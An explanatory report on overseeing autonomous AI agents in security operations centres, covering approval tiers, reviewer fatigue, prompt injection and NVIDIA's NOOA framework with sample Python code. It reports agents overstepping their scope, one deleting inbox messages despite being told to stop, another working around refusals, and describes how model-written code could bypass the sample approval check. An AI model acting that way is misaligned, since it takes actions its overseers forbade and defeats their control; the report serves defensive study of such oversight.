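# Monitoring and governing autonomous AI agents in security operations: oversight frameworks and their limits

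## What are AI agents in security operations, and what does it mean to govern them?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a software tool, reading the result and choosing again. A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the team and systems that detect, investigate and respond to security incidents in an organisation. SOCs now use AI agents to investigate alerts, and some of these agents can also respond, for example by cutting a computer off the network or disabling an account. Governing such an agent means observing what it does, constraining what it can do and auditing what it has done.

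AI agents appeal to security teams mostly because of the volume of alerts. At operational scale, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). Someone has to triage each alert, either closing it or escalating it for deeper investigation. Escalating a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but closing a real alert is worse because nobody may ever look at it again, and the attack continues.

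### A phishing alert

Suppose an employee in a finance department gets an email linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page and enters her password there. A mail filter raises an alert, and the ticketing system, where the SOC keeps its cases, opens a ticket. An agent picks up the ticket, retrieves the email and looks up the link. It then searches the logs (usually through a SIEM, a system that collects records from servers, firewalls and sign-in services) and finds a successful login to her account from a country where she has never worked, nine minutes after the email arrived. Next it queries the endpoint detection software, which runs on every laptop, records what programs do there and can isolate the machine on command. The agent concludes that an attacker controls the account. It can isolate the laptop, disable the account, or do both.

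If the conclusion is right, the attacker loses access within minutes, but if it is wrong, the employee can't work, perhaps on the day she runs the payroll. Mistakes with other machines do more harm. Barnes (2026) points out in *OpenSec* that isolating the wrong server takes production down.

SOCs automated responses like these long before language models. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes traditional incident response as reliant on structured protocols and automated processes. These usually take the form of a playbook, a response procedure that engineers write in advance and software executes step by step. A phishing playbook might delete the email from every mailbox, reset the recipient's password and open a ticket, always in that order. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, uses fixed rules of this kind as its first tier. Each detector responds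 to one unambiguous event, such as a connection to a known attacker's address, with one set action, such as ending the session. The second tier is a language model agent that receives the first tier's decisions in its prompt, so that it adds to them instead of repeating them.

This difference matters for governance because a reviewer can read a whole playbook before anyone switches it on, but can't review an agent's steps in advance, since the agent chooses them as it examines the evidence. This also lets the agent handle cases for which nobody wrote a procedure. That flexibility is useful because the platforms that run playbooks still need substantial customisation and manual effort when incidents vary, according to Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*.

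### The loop and the harness

Jajodia and colleagues built an agent on the most common pattern, a cycle of thought, action and observation. In the phishing case, the model first receives the ticket, its instructions and a list of tools. It writes a short plan ("check recent logins for this account") and a tool call, a request to run a function, query a system or change something. The model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, runs the call, adds the result to the model's context and prompts the model for the next step. The harness also keeps the state of the investigation between steps and shortens long results. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of budget.

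Most of what an agent can do depends on its harness. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for a university SOC. It can call only a fixed set of functions, the harness checks the arguments of each call, and every function is read-only, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing. Jajodia and colleagues gave their test agent a command line in an isolated environment and let it install further tools. Both agents run the same loop, but a bad decision by the second can have much larger effects.

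### What SOC agents do, and how well

Much of what SOC staff do with language models is simpler than the phishing case. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study in which 45 analysts in one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, using it as a chatbot rather than an agent. They most often asked what a command meant (31% of queries), and 22% of queries concerned writing or editing text.

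Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and collected 15 uses for language models. Reports and summaries of threat intelligence ranked as both valuable and feasible, but a majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The practitioners disagreed about automatic response. One analyst called it too risky, while another thought delay was the greater danger: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response, including triage of alerts about an account logging in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

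Vendors describe much more advanced use of agents. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC* (2026), a marketing white paper, claims that custom agents autonomously investigate 75% of the incidents that reach the company's own security team. The figure doesn't measure how often those investigations are right.

The best evidence on an agent in daily use comes from Banstola and colleagues, who spent 14 months inside the university SOC. Across 108 tickets, analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91%, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. On 34 tickets they kept the investigation but deleted the proposed action, usually after a verdict of "uncertain". Fifteen of the alerts that the agent couldn't settle involved one type of network tunnel, which looks odd but is ordinary on a campus where many students use their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of their tools contained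 that information. These acceptance rates are a weak proxy for accuracy, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring and read the agent's reasoning before deciding.

Agents look worse in tests where the correct answers are known. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to five common agent designs, all built on the model GPT-4.1. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The agents repeatedly treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One standard design, which alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, against 30.3% when at least one search returned records. In the phishing case, an agent with this fault that searched the wrong hour of login records would find nothing and close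 the ticket.

The researchers then built a design that requires stronger evidence before closing an alert and uses separate model instances to challenge and judge the proposed verdict. It missed 3.1%, but sent more alerts to analysts (18.4%, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others). All the designs used the same model, so the difference comes from how the harness organised the work. These results call for caution because nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and the new design missed all three alerts of a rarer kind.

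Deeper investigation is even harder. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 25 incident exercises of the kind used to train junior analysts. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average exercise, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25.

Unlike the evidence so far, Barnes's simulation measures agents that act. It is close to the phishing case: the agent can read email and logs, isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user, while a simulated attacker moves from the stolen password towards the company's data. Four models each ran 40 episodes. They took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes, although they also identified the real threat whenever they acted. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. Every episode contained an attack, and the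 prompt listed all the containment tools with examples, which probably encouraged the models to use them. In a live queue, where nearly everything is harmless, agents might well show the opposite fault, which Tsegai and colleagues found.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) puts both faults into one simulation, fed with a triage model's verdicts on 73 attack cases.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews per day |
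|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic action on confident verdicts | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automation was three times faster but contained about half as many attacks, because the model had closed some of the others as harmless. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity.

The only randomised trial among these studies comes from a vendor. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own product on 167 security analysts. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because the agent closed the emails it judged harmless and left a shorter queue. Bono also planted false verdicts to test whether analysts would catch the agent's mistakes. Analysts who saw a malicious email labelled "not malicious" missed it 46% of the time, compared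 with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people needn't review the harmless verdicts, since they tend to agree with the agent anyway. The same result could equally mean that a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first is a weak check on it.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. I would put more weight on how much the results varied between harnesses. The same model missed 40% of attacks in one harness and 3% in another, so a SOC can learn little about the agent it will run from an accuracy figure for the model alone.

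### Three sources of harmful action

If the agent in the finance employee example does something harmful, it may simply have made a mistake. For instance, it might disable her account because of a login from abroad when she is on holiday. Nobody attacked the agent, and it stayed within its scope, the systems, data and actions that the SOC authorised it to use for the task. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, since large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backups.

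An outsider can also cause harm by manipulating the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in data the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A SOC agent can't avoid this risk, because it has to read emails and logs that attackers wrote, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as its instructions. In Barnes's simulation, crude attempts rarely worked, but text that fitted the context of the case influenced the agent's tool calls 15% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. In the phishing case, a successful injection could lead the agent to close the ticket or isolate a machine that the attacker wants offline.

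The agent may also pursue its task beyond its scope. Suppose it correctly identifies the phishing email, finds the same message in forty other mailboxes, and disables all forty accounts when the SOC had authorised it to deal with one. Its facts are right and no outsider is involved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, treats agents that act against the systems around them as a risk separate from ordinary software compromise. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell agent testing or monitoring, but the 2026 incidents described later show that the risk is real.

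The distinction matters because controls don't carry over from one source to another. Better evidence rules, like those Tsegai and colleagues designed, reduce honest errors but don't guarantee protection against an attacker who plants the evidence, since the investigating and judging models read the same email. A filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming mail doesn't help with the holiday login. A hard limit of one account per ticket would stop the forty-account sweep, whatever the agent's reasons, but would still let the agent disable the wrong account. A test on recorded alerts measures only honest error, so even a high score is no evidence about the other two sources.

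### Governing the SOC's agents, and watching everyone else's

People often use "agent security" for two separate jobs without distinguishing them. One is governing the agents that the SOC itself uses, such as the phishing agent. The other is using the SOC to monitor every other agent in the organisation, such as the sales team's assistant, the developers' coding agents and any agents the finance department has recently bought. Microsoft advises security teams to keep an inventory of agents, verify what each one can access and enforce least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed.

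The SOC has different control and visibility in each job. It chose the harness of its own agent, knows the agent's task, and can read the full trace, which is the time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results. It may see only logins and network connections from the sales team's agent, without knowing what anyone asked that agent to do. A single ticket can also involve both jobs. If the compromised account in the phishing case belongs to an agent, one agent is investigating another, and the SOC has to judge the conduct of both.

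Either way, governing comes down to the same three activities, and they work at different moments.

Constraints apply mainly before the agent acts. Administrators set the agent's permissions when they deploy it. When the agent asks to disable the account, a policy check run by software outside the model can allow, refuse or hold the request. For some actions, a person must also approve. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed SOC agent, first runs a containment command on a simulated copy of the network to catch blunders such as quarantining the only working name server. Some constraints continue to apply during the action. The main example is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent can reach.

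Observing happens while the agent acts. A person or a program follows the trace as it grows and looks for signs of trouble, such as a query about an employee who has nothing to do with the ticket. To prevent harm, the observer must also be able to halt the run quickly, because disabling an account takes seconds. A monitor that raises a flag five minutes later is too late for the first account but may be in time for most of the forty.

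Auditing takes place after the agent acts and relies on an audit record, the stored evidence that lets someone reconstruct what the agent did and check it against policy. Microsoft recommends that this record show the decision, the data behind it, the agent's confidence and whether a person reviewed it. Such records are useful for catching small errors. On one ticket in the university SOC, the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. It had made the domain up, and nothing in the draft report showed this. An analyst noticed only after asking where the domain had come from. Audits are also the main way to find attacks that an agent wrongly closed, because an agent that triages on its own needs permission to close alerts, so a permission check won't block a wrong closure.

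## When must a person approve what an agent does?

Most teams that run security agents sort actions into three tiers, according to Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents*. Low-risk actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run under supervision, and high-risk actions need a person's approval. The tiers address a dilemma described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). People who get too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, but an agent that prompts them too rarely can do irreversible damage.

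An action's risk depends mostly on whether the SOC can undo it, how far a mistake would reach, and what an attacker gains while the agent waits for approval. A useful test of reversibility, from the security specialist Zeltser, is whether someone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. By these criteria, five actions from the phishing case carry quite different risks.

| Action | Can the SOC undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Cost of delay | Reasonable tier |
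|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the employee's login records | Nothing to undo, though a broad search can expose private data | One person's records | The investigation stalls | Runs alone |
| Isolate her laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person's work | Low, unless the attacker has also put software on it | Supervised |
| Disable her account | Yes, but a missed payroll run stays missed | One person, or everyone she pays | High, because the attacker is signed in | Supervised, with a limit of one account |
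| Delete the email from every mailbox | Only from a saved copy | Every recipient | Moderate, because others may click the link | Approval |
| Close the ticket as harmless | Yes, if anyone notices | The whole company, if the attack is real | Almost none | Approval |

A wrongly closed ticket can be reopened with one click, but people are unlikely to notice the mistake once the agent has closed it. Reversibility alone is therefore not enough to decide whether the agent may close tickets without approval. A busy SOC can't approve every closure, so it might review a sample and require approval only when the evidence includes something like a successful login from abroad.

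### Approval and supervision

Approval and supervision differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the agent needs approval to disable a compromised account and the analyst is at lunch, the attacker stays signed in. If the analyst only supervises, the agent disables the account and she can reverse this when she gets back. Practitioners often call the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop".

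People seem to move from approval towards supervision as they get used to an agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces usage data from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let more actions run without approving each one. Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That suits programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of the code. In a SOC, it suits a long sequence that an analyst can halt partway, such as disabling forty accounts, but not a single permanent deletion.

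Software outside the model has to enforce either arrangement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A refusal can also achieve less than the reviewer intended. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

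### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Someone has to decide these tiers and write them down. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for doing so, with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. It uses five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: a person does all the work.
- Level 1: the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
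- Level 2: the agent acts after a person approves each action.
- Level 3: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Level 4: the agent acts alone, and a person audits afterwards.

A security leader sets the level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. "Write" covers changes that the agent can itself reverse in the same system, such as isolating a laptop or disabling an account. Purging email counts as "delete" even if the SOC keeps a quarantine copy, because someone might misconfigure the quarantine. Zeltser gives this sample row, with invented values:

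| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Endpoint isolation, which starts with a detection |
| Autonomy by action class | Read at level 4; write (isolating computers) at level 2 |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business depends on, so each isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrong one in minutes |
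| Reevaluation trigger and expiry | Two false isolations in a quarter hold the agent at level 2 or return it there; an accurate quarter justifies level 3 for high-confidence detections and up to five workstations per incident; the row expires on the matrix's default date |

When a row expires, any level above 2 drops to 2 until the accountable person renews the row. This deliberately creates many approval requests, to give that person a reason to look at the row again.

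Zeltser also advises caution when an agent reads text from outsiders, because that text could contain a prompt injection. In those workflows, high-impact or irreversible actions should stay at level 2 or below, or have tighter limits. The phishing case begins with an attacker's email, so a SOC that kept these actions at level 2 or below would need a person to approve nearly every containment action.

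### Permission is not competence

Elastic, which sells security software, objects that a tier sets what an agent may do but doesn't show that the agent does it well. A triage agent that marked every alert as a false positive would never trigger an approval gate, because it would be acting within its tier. The objection applies equally to the matrix.

Elastic and Zeltser both make an agent's autonomy depend on its track record, but a good record can be weak evidence. Suppose an agent isolates 30 machines in a quarter, and each isolation has a 5% chance of being wrong. It would still have about a 21% chance of making no mistakes (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The record also covers only the machines the agent isolated, so it leaves out any infected machines it didn't isolate.

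Zeltser and Elastic disagree about what should happen when the model changes. Zeltser would reopen the decision to give the agent autonomy, since the agent earned it with the old model. Elastic argues that a SOC can write down its investigation method separately from the model, test it, and extend that trust to the new model after a targeted check. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the same model did far better in one harness than in others, which supports the idea that method matters. But the tests don't show that a method that works with one model will work with the next, so reopening the decision seems safer.

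### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the agents in a hypothetical SOC make 400 approval requests a day and each takes a reviewer 3 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, or two and a half people working full eight-hour shifts. If 2% of the requests are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they would stop an average of 5.6 of the 8 wrong requests each day and approve the other 2.4.

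The SOC could instead let 360 of the 400 actions run within fixed limits and send only 40 to a person, which would cut review time to 2 hours. But if the error rate is the same in both groups, 7.2 wrong actions would run without review and reviewers would miss another 0.24, roughly tripling the total. This is worthwhile only if the SOC can easily reverse the 360 and can't reverse the 40, so sorting the actions correctly matters more than reducing the number of prompts.

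### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers may catch less than the assumed 70%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A related problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

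Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the worst result for reviewers. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, reviewers in the invented SOC would approve an average of 6.9 of the 8 wrong requests. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated approver. In its data from real users, people approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do use their judgement when the question is worth asking.

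The information in an approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless if the prompt shows only this last step. The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

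| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but the volunteers took twice as long and refused a few more legitimate requests. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Reviewers in a SOC where only 2% of requests are wrong would probably also be less alert than the volunteers, who saw an unsafe request half the time.

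Yan found that people who set rules in advance blocked fewer of an agent's overreaching actions than people who approved every action individually. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Those who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first wrote their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The cause is unclear, and Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group separately, which weakens the comparison.

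Outside experiments, some people let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any scheme that gives an agent more autonomy based on its past approvals, because reflexive approvals look the same in the log as careful ones. Elastic suggests measuring how long each approval takes. If every approval takes three seconds, however complex the case, nobody is really reviewing the agent's work.

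### Are analysts better reviewers?

Most of these participants weren't security analysts, and experts may do better on their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI advice was wrong, the odds of following it were about 60% lower for West Point participants than for the public.

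Bono's phishing trial is a counterexample, because professional analysts doing a familiar task still often accepted the agent's false "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had correctly told them that 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts in their queue were right. Following the agent also helped them with harmless emails, which they judged correctly 86% of the time, against 65% for analysts without it. When the agent falsely labelled an email malicious, they did about as badly as the analysts without it. Their deference was reasonable on average, so telling analysts to be more sceptical may not prevent these errors.

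Making the agent's work easier to check looks more promising, because an analyst who has to repeat the whole investigation to check it saves no work. The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues had their agent present evidence in the same form as an analyst would, and later added screenshots of each lookup. They concluded that ease of verification was the biggest factor in whether analysts used the agent's work.

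### A person at every step, or enforced limits?

The best argument for requiring a person's approval at every consequential step is that an action can be within an agent's limits and still be wrong. Software can check that the employee's account is within scope and that the agent has disabled only one account today. Those checks won't reveal that she is on holiday in the country where the login came from, but an analyst can call her and ask. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that final responsibility for incident response must rest with people, and some laws also require human oversight. In the simulation with 73 attack cases, review of every alert contained nearly twice as many attacks as automatic action did. Supporters of approval can also argue that the poor results above come from bad prompts and bored testers. Even Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to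 production systems.

Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues the opposite in Security Management's *The Authority Gap*. When an agent processes thousands of data points a second, he says, a human reviewer can only rubber-stamp its decisions, which adds delay and a false sense of security. He wants people to audit the agent's limits instead of its individual actions. A limit such as one account per ticket works equally well however many requests the agent handles. The security chiefs in Thurner and colleagues' interviews also considered automation essential, because their systems raise billions of alerts a day. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, detailed, policy-governed permissions for agents came third in importance.

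Tidwell's article is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic and the tests on fatigue support him on routine actions, though they don't support removing human approval for irreversible ones. With 40 requests a day instead of 400, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, enough to read the evidence and make a phone call, and finish in under seven hours. Limits can cap the damage from the actions that no one reviews.

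### A second agent as the second approver

For the most dangerous actions, an organisation may require two approvals. If two people each miss 30% of wrong requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both. In the invented SOC, this would reduce the number of wrong actions approved from 2.4 a day to 0.7. But if the second approver misses everything the first one missed, the number stays at 2.4 and the second approval only adds work.

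A person is usually a stronger second approver than another AI agent, although using an agent might save a SOC time. Similar models probably share blind spots because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. If the first agent treats an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless, a second copy of the model may do the same. An email that manipulates one can also manipulate the other, because both read it. A person makes different mistakes and can get evidence that isn't in the ticket. This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

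In Anthropic's experiment, an automated approver, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. Human testers caught only 6 of those 116, so a tired person behind a good automated check adds very little. The experiment doesn't measure blind spots that the agent and the approver share, because researchers planted the commands instead of letting the agent choose them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the approver missed 17% of real cases of agents overstepping in an earlier Anthropic benchmark.

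An AI approver can usefully screen requests before a person sees them, but is a poor substitute for a second person. A SOC that uses one anyway can reduce its overlap with the first agent by choosing a model from another developer and giving it a source of evidence that the first agent doesn't read. The SOC should also show the approver a record of what the first agent did, as Hossain and colleagues' system does for human reviewers, instead of the agent's own account.

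## Does writing an agent as a software object make it easier to govern?

A SOC that wants a person to approve each decision to isolate a laptop has to put that rule somewhere in the agent's software. Developers often spread an agent over prompt templates, tool descriptions, configuration files and the code that joins them, so a reviewer has to read all of these to work out what the agent can do. In July 2026, NVIDIA released NVIDIA-labs OO Agents (NOOA), an open-source framework that puts them into one piece of Python code. NVIDIA claims teams can then review, test and compare agents with the tools they already use for other software.

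NVIDIA's argument for NOOA is that "open weights and data alone do not make the whole agent inspectable", because so much depends on the harness. The framework is still at an early stage. Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new agent framework NOOA with a local LLM* gives its version as 0.0.8.

### How NOOA works

In Python, a class is a template that groups data with the functions that work on it, and an object is one thing made from that template. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent as an object. The object's functions, called methods, are the actions the model can take, and its fields hold the agent's state. Docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of a class or method, serve as prompts. Type annotations, which state what kind of value a method takes or returns, serve as contracts.

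A method normally contains the steps the computer carries out. In NOOA, a developer can write an ellipsis ("...") in place of those steps, and the model then works out the result at run time. Any method with real code runs as ordinary Python, without a model.

The developer chooses a strategy for each ellipsis method. The simpler one, Predict, makes a single model call, checks that the answer has the right type and tries again if it doesn't. It suits jobs such as sorting an email into "phishing" or "spam". The default, CodeAct, runs a loop:

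1. The harness builds a prompt from fixed instructions, the history of the run and a fresh view of the agent's state.
2. The model either writes some Python or submits a result.
3. If the model wrote code, the harness runs it, adds the output or error to the history and returns to step 1.
4. If the model submitted a result, the harness compares it with the return type. A valid result ends the run, and an invalid one sends the model an error message and another turn.

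The model's code works on live objects instead of text copies. If a search returns 200,000 login records, the prompt shows only their type, number and a few examples, while the code can go through all of them. This keeps the prompt much shorter, but it also means the model may write a rule for records it has never read.

The history is append-only. The harness adds an entry for each tool call, code output and returned value, and gives each entry its own tag so that code can look it up later. When the history gets long, a summary can replace old entries in the prompt, but the originals stay searchable.

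### The phishing agent as a class

Here is a simplified version of the phishing agent in this style. `LogSearch`, `EndpointClient` and `ApprovalQueue` stand for connections to systems the SOC already runs.

```python
class Verdict(BaseModel):
    outcome: Literal["compromised", "harmless", "uncertain"]
    evidence: list[str] = Field(min_length=1)

class PhishingAgent(Agent):
    """You investigate phishing alerts for a security team."""
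    ticket: Ticket
    logs: LogSearch
    endpoint: EndpointClient
    approvals: ApprovalQueue

    def isolate_laptop(self, name: str) -> str:
        """Isolate the laptop in this ticket, once an analyst approves."""
        if name != self.ticket.laptop:
            return "refused: not the laptop in this ticket"
        if not self.approvals.granted(self.ticket.id, name):
            self.approvals.request(self.ticket.id, name)
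            return "held: waiting for an analyst"
        self.endpoint.isolate(name)
        return "isolated"

    async def investigate(self) -> Verdict:
        """Find out whether an attacker controls the account."""
        ...
```

The model carries out `investigate`. It searches the logs, and if it concludes that an attacker controls the account, it calls `isolate_laptop`. That method is ordinary code that rejects any laptop except the one in the ticket and holds the request until an analyst approves it. A persuasive email from the attacker might affect what the model requests, but it can't change these checks.

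### What a reviewer can inspect, test and compare

A reviewer can read the approval rule in a few lines. The rule also applies every time the agent calls `isolate_laptop`, unlike the "confirm before acting" instruction in Yan's inbox example.

The rule is also easy to test, because the test doesn't need a model. A developer can connect the agent to a fake endpoint system, ask it to isolate the laptop without an approval, and confirm that nothing happened:

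```python
def test_isolation_waits_for_approval():
    agent = make_test_agent(laptop="FIN-114", approved=[])
    assert agent.isolate_laptop("FIN-114").startswith("held")
    assert agent.endpoint.isolated == []
```

Version control then shows the changes between releases in one list, whether someone removes the approval test, adds a method that disables accounts or rewrites a prompt. The developer can also name a model for each method, so a switch to a cheaper model for `investigate` would appear there too. Zeltser and Elastic disagree over what to do when the model changes, but this list at least lets a SOC see that it has changed.

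The ellipsis methods are harder to review. Reading a new prompt doesn't reveal how the model will respond to it, so the team has to run the agent again, and more than once, because a single successful run could easily miss an intermittent fault. Furgale and colleagues ran each of their 88 interface tests five times on ten models. All five runs passed in 94% of the 880 combinations of test and model. Three combinations failed every time, and the rest passed on some runs and failed on others.

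An agent can also change without any edit to its code. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and NOOA has an optional memory where the agent stores facts and procedures for later sessions. If the phishing agent stored the conclusion from one case that logins from Portugal are harmless, it might apply that to the next case. The memory is a single database file that people can read, so a reviewer comparing two versions of the agent should also compare their memory files.

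### What the types don't control

The return type of `investigate` constrains only its answer. Suppose the agent isolates the laptop with an analyst's approval and then submits a verdict without evidence. The harness rejects the verdict and asks for another, but the laptop stays offline. Furgale and colleagues say that temporary variables disappear when a method returns, while changes made through the agent object or a software library can persist, as in any Python program.

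An answer can have the right type and still be wrong. In the hardest of the interface tests, models had to label 50 short texts as positive, negative or neutral. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 50 correctly, but then retyped the list instead of returning the stored one, and left out an item. The 49 labels still matched the return type, which required only a list of labels. GPT-5.4 Mini's failure would worry a SOC more. It wrote keyword rules based on the 25 texts in the preview and applied them to all 50. An agent that did the same with login records could wrongly return "harmless", and that answer would still match the return type.

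Types also constrain the agent less than the word "contract" suggests. NOOA checks the inputs and results of ellipsis methods, but when the model's code calls an ordinary method, Python doesn't check the annotations. The annotation `name: str` in `isolate_laptop` wouldn't stop the model's code from passing a value that isn't a string. Any check that matters has to be in the body of the method, as the comparison with the ticket is.

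The methods also don't list everything the agent can do. The model writes general Python, and NOOA gives that code access to the libraries and constants in the agent's source file. A reviewer should therefore read each import at the top of the file as a possible permission. The model can also write new ellipsis functions during a run and start many of them in parallel, so some of the prompts that run were never in the reviewed code.

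The history also lacks a separate entry for each action. Furgale and colleagues describe entries for model-written code and its output, but not for each ordinary method call inside the code. One piece of code can loop over forty accounts, so a method that changes something important should write its own log entry.

### Why the approval test can fail

The phishing class above has a serious flaw because the model's code can bypass the approval test. The test is in `isolate_laptop`, but the code can directly use the field `endpoint`, which holds the connection that isolates machines. An agent that did so would isolate the laptop without approval, and the unit test would still pass.

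Hiding the field wouldn't solve the problem. Encapsulation keeps an object's internal parts behind its public methods so that other code doesn't depend on them by accident, and it relies on other programmers' cooperation. A security boundary has to hold even against code written to get around it, and Python offers no such protection within a program. Starting a field's name with an underscore marks it as private only by convention. Some languages enforce privacy more strictly, but the operating system still gives the whole running program one set of permissions. If the program holds a credential that can isolate laptops, code inside the program may be able to use it.

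NOOA runs the model's code inside the same running program as the agent. It first screens the code, rejecting certain dangerous functions and attempts to attach new functions to the agent. But Furgale and colleagues write in their limitations section that this check "protects the agent loop, not the host". They compare NOOA to any harness that gives its model a command line, and say that a container, virtual machine or permission system has to enclose the whole agent. NVIDIA also warns on the download page that model-written code may take dangerous or unwanted actions, including sending out private data.

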